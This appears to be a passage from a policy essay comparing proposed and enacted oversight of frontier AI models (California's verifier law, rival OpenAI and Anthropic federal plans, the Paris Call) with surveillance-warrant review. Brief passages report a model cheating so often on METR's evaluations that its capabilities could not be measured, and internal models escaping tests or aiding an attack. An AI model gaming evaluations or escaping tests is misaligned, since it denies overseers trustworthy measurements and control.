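An American company may still find it hard to ignore the government. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary testing programme. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, the policy writer Dean Ball argues that the programme worked as compulsory pre-approval from the start. By his account, the administration revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, and OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. The restrictions did not last. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, and a later version of Fable is generally available.

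If Ball is right, the United States briefly had a licensing system for AI models without a law establishing one. A FISA court judge who denies a final application must give written reasons, but a government can ask a company to hold back a model in private. Such requests also go uncounted, much as the drafts refused by the FISA court did before 2015.

### State-approved private verifiers

California is trying to build a supply of qualified assessors before deciding whether to require them. On 9 September Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which covers private "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405, which covers AI auditors more broadly. The state has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for approving verifiers. It must set up a registry of auditors a year later, and from then on only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers, according to Xinhua's *California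 enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes how legislators narrowed the bill. In an early version, private bodies would have certified models as safe, and developers could have used the certification as a defence in injury lawsuits. Legislators later reduced the defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and then removed the presumption too. In August 2026 they also dropped a proposed state commission on AI safety. Under the final law, no company has to hire a verifier to develop or deploy a model. If a company is sued, the court can consider an audit that followed the state's standards, but the audit does not decide the case.

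A verifier may charge market rates to the company it assesses, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. It must stay free of the company's control, and the state will have procedures for removing verifiers that have conflicts of interest or issue misleading reports. Each verifier must report annually on its methods and funding, but it does not have to disclose how many models it assessed or how many fell short, so the public will not be able to calculate even a crude approval rate.

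The software industry was divided. In a letter to the bill's author on 25 August, the Business Software Alliance (2026) called the scheme premature and complained that a verifier would need no minimum experience or independently tested methods. It also feared that companies would feel obliged to buy "voluntary" audits to protect themselves in court. The letter lists OpenAI among the alliance's members, but OpenAI endorsed the bill two weeks later. The alliance's fear is plausible, though people who want compulsory audits might welcome that pressure on companies. Its complaint about experience is a stronger objection, because an official label on an incompetent verifier could be worse than no label.

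### Two proposals for federal review

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published rival plans for national legislation. Both would involve the government before a release, but they differ on whether the government could block it.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes requiring a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide, and would have to publish the findings and its response. Large developers would also need a yearly audit, and those above certain capability thresholds would need periodic technical assessments by certified outsiders. The assessments would cover internal deployments and monitoring, as well as progress towards AI that improves itself. In return, Congress would override state laws on the same risks.

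If CAISI missed its deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff, the developer could go ahead without penalty. This would protect companies from a slow agency, but it would also let Congress or a president prevent the evaluation by underfunding the agency. The British emergency procedure handles delay better, because urgent surveillance can start before a judge reviews it but must stop if the judge refuses it.

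Anthropic's plan, published eight days later, is modelled on aircraft safety. The government could block a deployment that failed its tests or reverse one that had already happened, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. This is the only one of these schemes that resembles a warrant, because the company would have to pass outside tests before deploying. The government could also revisit an approval, which a warrant judge does not usually do.

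Congress has passed neither plan. Lehane wrote in September that several serious safety proposals were taking shape there and urged lawmakers to act before they adjourned. The most drastic bill introduced that month, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would impose a ban instead of requiring review. Reason reported in November that it would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. Bills that have not passed will expire when the new Congress meets in January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

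International commitments are weaker still. In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November, six countries and ten companies promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to support outside testing "where appropriate". A signatory can therefore decide that outside testing of its next model is not appropriate without breaking its promise. The Next Web reported that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not.

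### The seven questions

The table applies the seven questions from the first section to these laws and proposals.

| Instrument | Who appoints and pays? | Can it refuse? | Opposing side? | Evidence seen | Rechecks? | Refusals or changes published? | Decisions covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No outside reviewer | No | No | Company's reports | Attorney general can sue | None to publish | Releases; in California, summaries on internal use |
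| Illinois audits | Probably the developer | No | No | Depends on audit standards | Yes, yearly | Summary of audit | A year's work at a time |
| EU act and code | Developer picks evaluators; Commission is public | Only the Commission, after release | No | Commission can evaluate models | Commission can | Summaries of risk results | Models on the EU market; research disputed |
| CAISI and UK institute | Government | Not by law | No | What developers provide | No duty | No duty | Models developers submit |
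| SB 813 verifiers | Developer, from those the state approves | No | No | What developers provide | State can drop a verifier | No, only methods | What developers submit |
| OpenAI's plan | Government for releases | No | No | Model and safeguards | Yearly audits | Findings and response | Top public releases; periodic checks on internal use |
| Anthropic's plan | Government | Yes | Depends on the law | Depends on the law | Can reverse a release | Depends on the law | Deployments |
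| Paris Call | Not specified | No | No | Not specified | No | No | "Where appropriate" |

No law passed so far assigns anyone to argue against a release, although secrecy is less of an obstacle here than in warrant hearings. Only the European Commission has the legal power to stop a model, and it has not yet used that power against either company.

### Expertise and delay

Critics of government review doubt that officials understand frontier models well enough to judge them. OpenAI partly agrees, and wants CAISI to have secure funding, faster hiring, competitive pay and access to classified computers before it takes on compulsory evaluations. But OpenAI points out that the government has intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can match. A company's staff may know what a model can do in biology without knowing which missing step is holding back a real weapons programme.

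The warrant record suggests that a public reviewer can acquire technical skill if the law provides for it. The Dutch board, which includes a technical expert, noticed that a hacking request left out known risks. But the board was judging a technique against an established legal test, and researchers have no comparably settled way to measure whether a model will misbehave. Even METR's specialists couldn't get a figure they trusted for the length of tasks GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, because the model cheated so often. The history of warrants doesn't show whether a government office could do better.

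Delay matters most for models that are good at hacking, because defenders can use the same skills to fix software. Lehane cites what Greg Brockman calls the "defenders window", the limited time in which defenders can use frontier AI to strengthen important systems before attackers have widespread access to similar tools. A two-month review could use up much of that time.

Giving trusted defenders access during the review would partly address the problem of delay. OpenAI's plan already lets developers share models with testers and researchers while CAISI reviews them. Warrant review can also be fast, as the Dutch board decides nearly all its cases within a week. A frontier model takes far longer to assess than a wiretap request, but there are only a handful of frontier models a year. An emergency route would also help, though it would need policing, since some British public bodies misused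 theirs to get phone records faster.

The record of surveillance courts provides no evidence of how much harm a delay would do. That depends on how soon rivals, including those abroad, will release something similar, and on whether defenders or attackers would make better use of the extra weeks.

### Verifiers chosen by the companies they assess

A developer that can choose its verifier may look for a lenient one, and verifiers may be lenient to win business. California's ban on fees that depend on the result addresses only the most direct incentive for leniency, because a verifier may still fear losing the next contract.

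Even honest verifiers are less reliable if a company can consult several and publish only the best result. Suppose a developer consults three verifiers, each of which catches 80% of unfit models, and their mistakes are independent. All three will catch an unfit model about 51% of the time (0.8³), so the developer will get at least one pass the other 49% of the time. In practice, verifiers would probably miss some of the same problems, which would make shopping around less effective. But SB 813 does not require anyone to disclose a failed assessment, so outsiders would have no way of knowing that a developer had shopped around.

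Surveillance agencies do not hire the people who review their warrants, so the record of warrant oversight offers little direct evidence about reviewers who compete for clients. Financial auditors would be a better comparison, because their clients hire them. But the FISA court's precaution against agencies choosing a sympathetic judge is worth copying. California could assign verifiers to developers in rotation, or at least make developers register each assessment before it starts. The state could also recheck a random sample of the models each verifier passed, to estimate how many problems that verifier was missing.

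### Would a licensing body approve everything?

The warrant record is most relevant to this objection, and partly supports it. A licensing body would probably approve nearly every final application, because developers would learn its standards and fix or withdraw doubtful cases beforehand. But that would not make the body useless, since it could do much of its work by reviewing drafts, as the FISA court does.

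An outside review body's refusal rate would depend partly on the legal standard lawmakers told it to apply, which is probably one reason the Dutch board refuses more often than British judges do. If the law let developers release any model after completing a set of tests, the body would approve almost everything, however independent its members were.

The comparison is weaker on political pressure. A judge who refuses a wiretap disappoints one agency in secret, whereas a regulator that blocked a leading company's new model would face open pressure from investors, customers, and politicians worried about falling behind China. The warrant record cannot show how well a reviewer would resist that pressure. It also provides little evidence about the opposite danger, that a government would use a licence to punish a company it disliked.

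Licensing could also change which decisions reach the reviewer. If a company needs permission to release a model but not to use it internally, a strict regulator gives the company a reason to keep its most dangerous models in-house, where they can still escape from a test or speed up the development of their successors. A licence required only for release would not have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.
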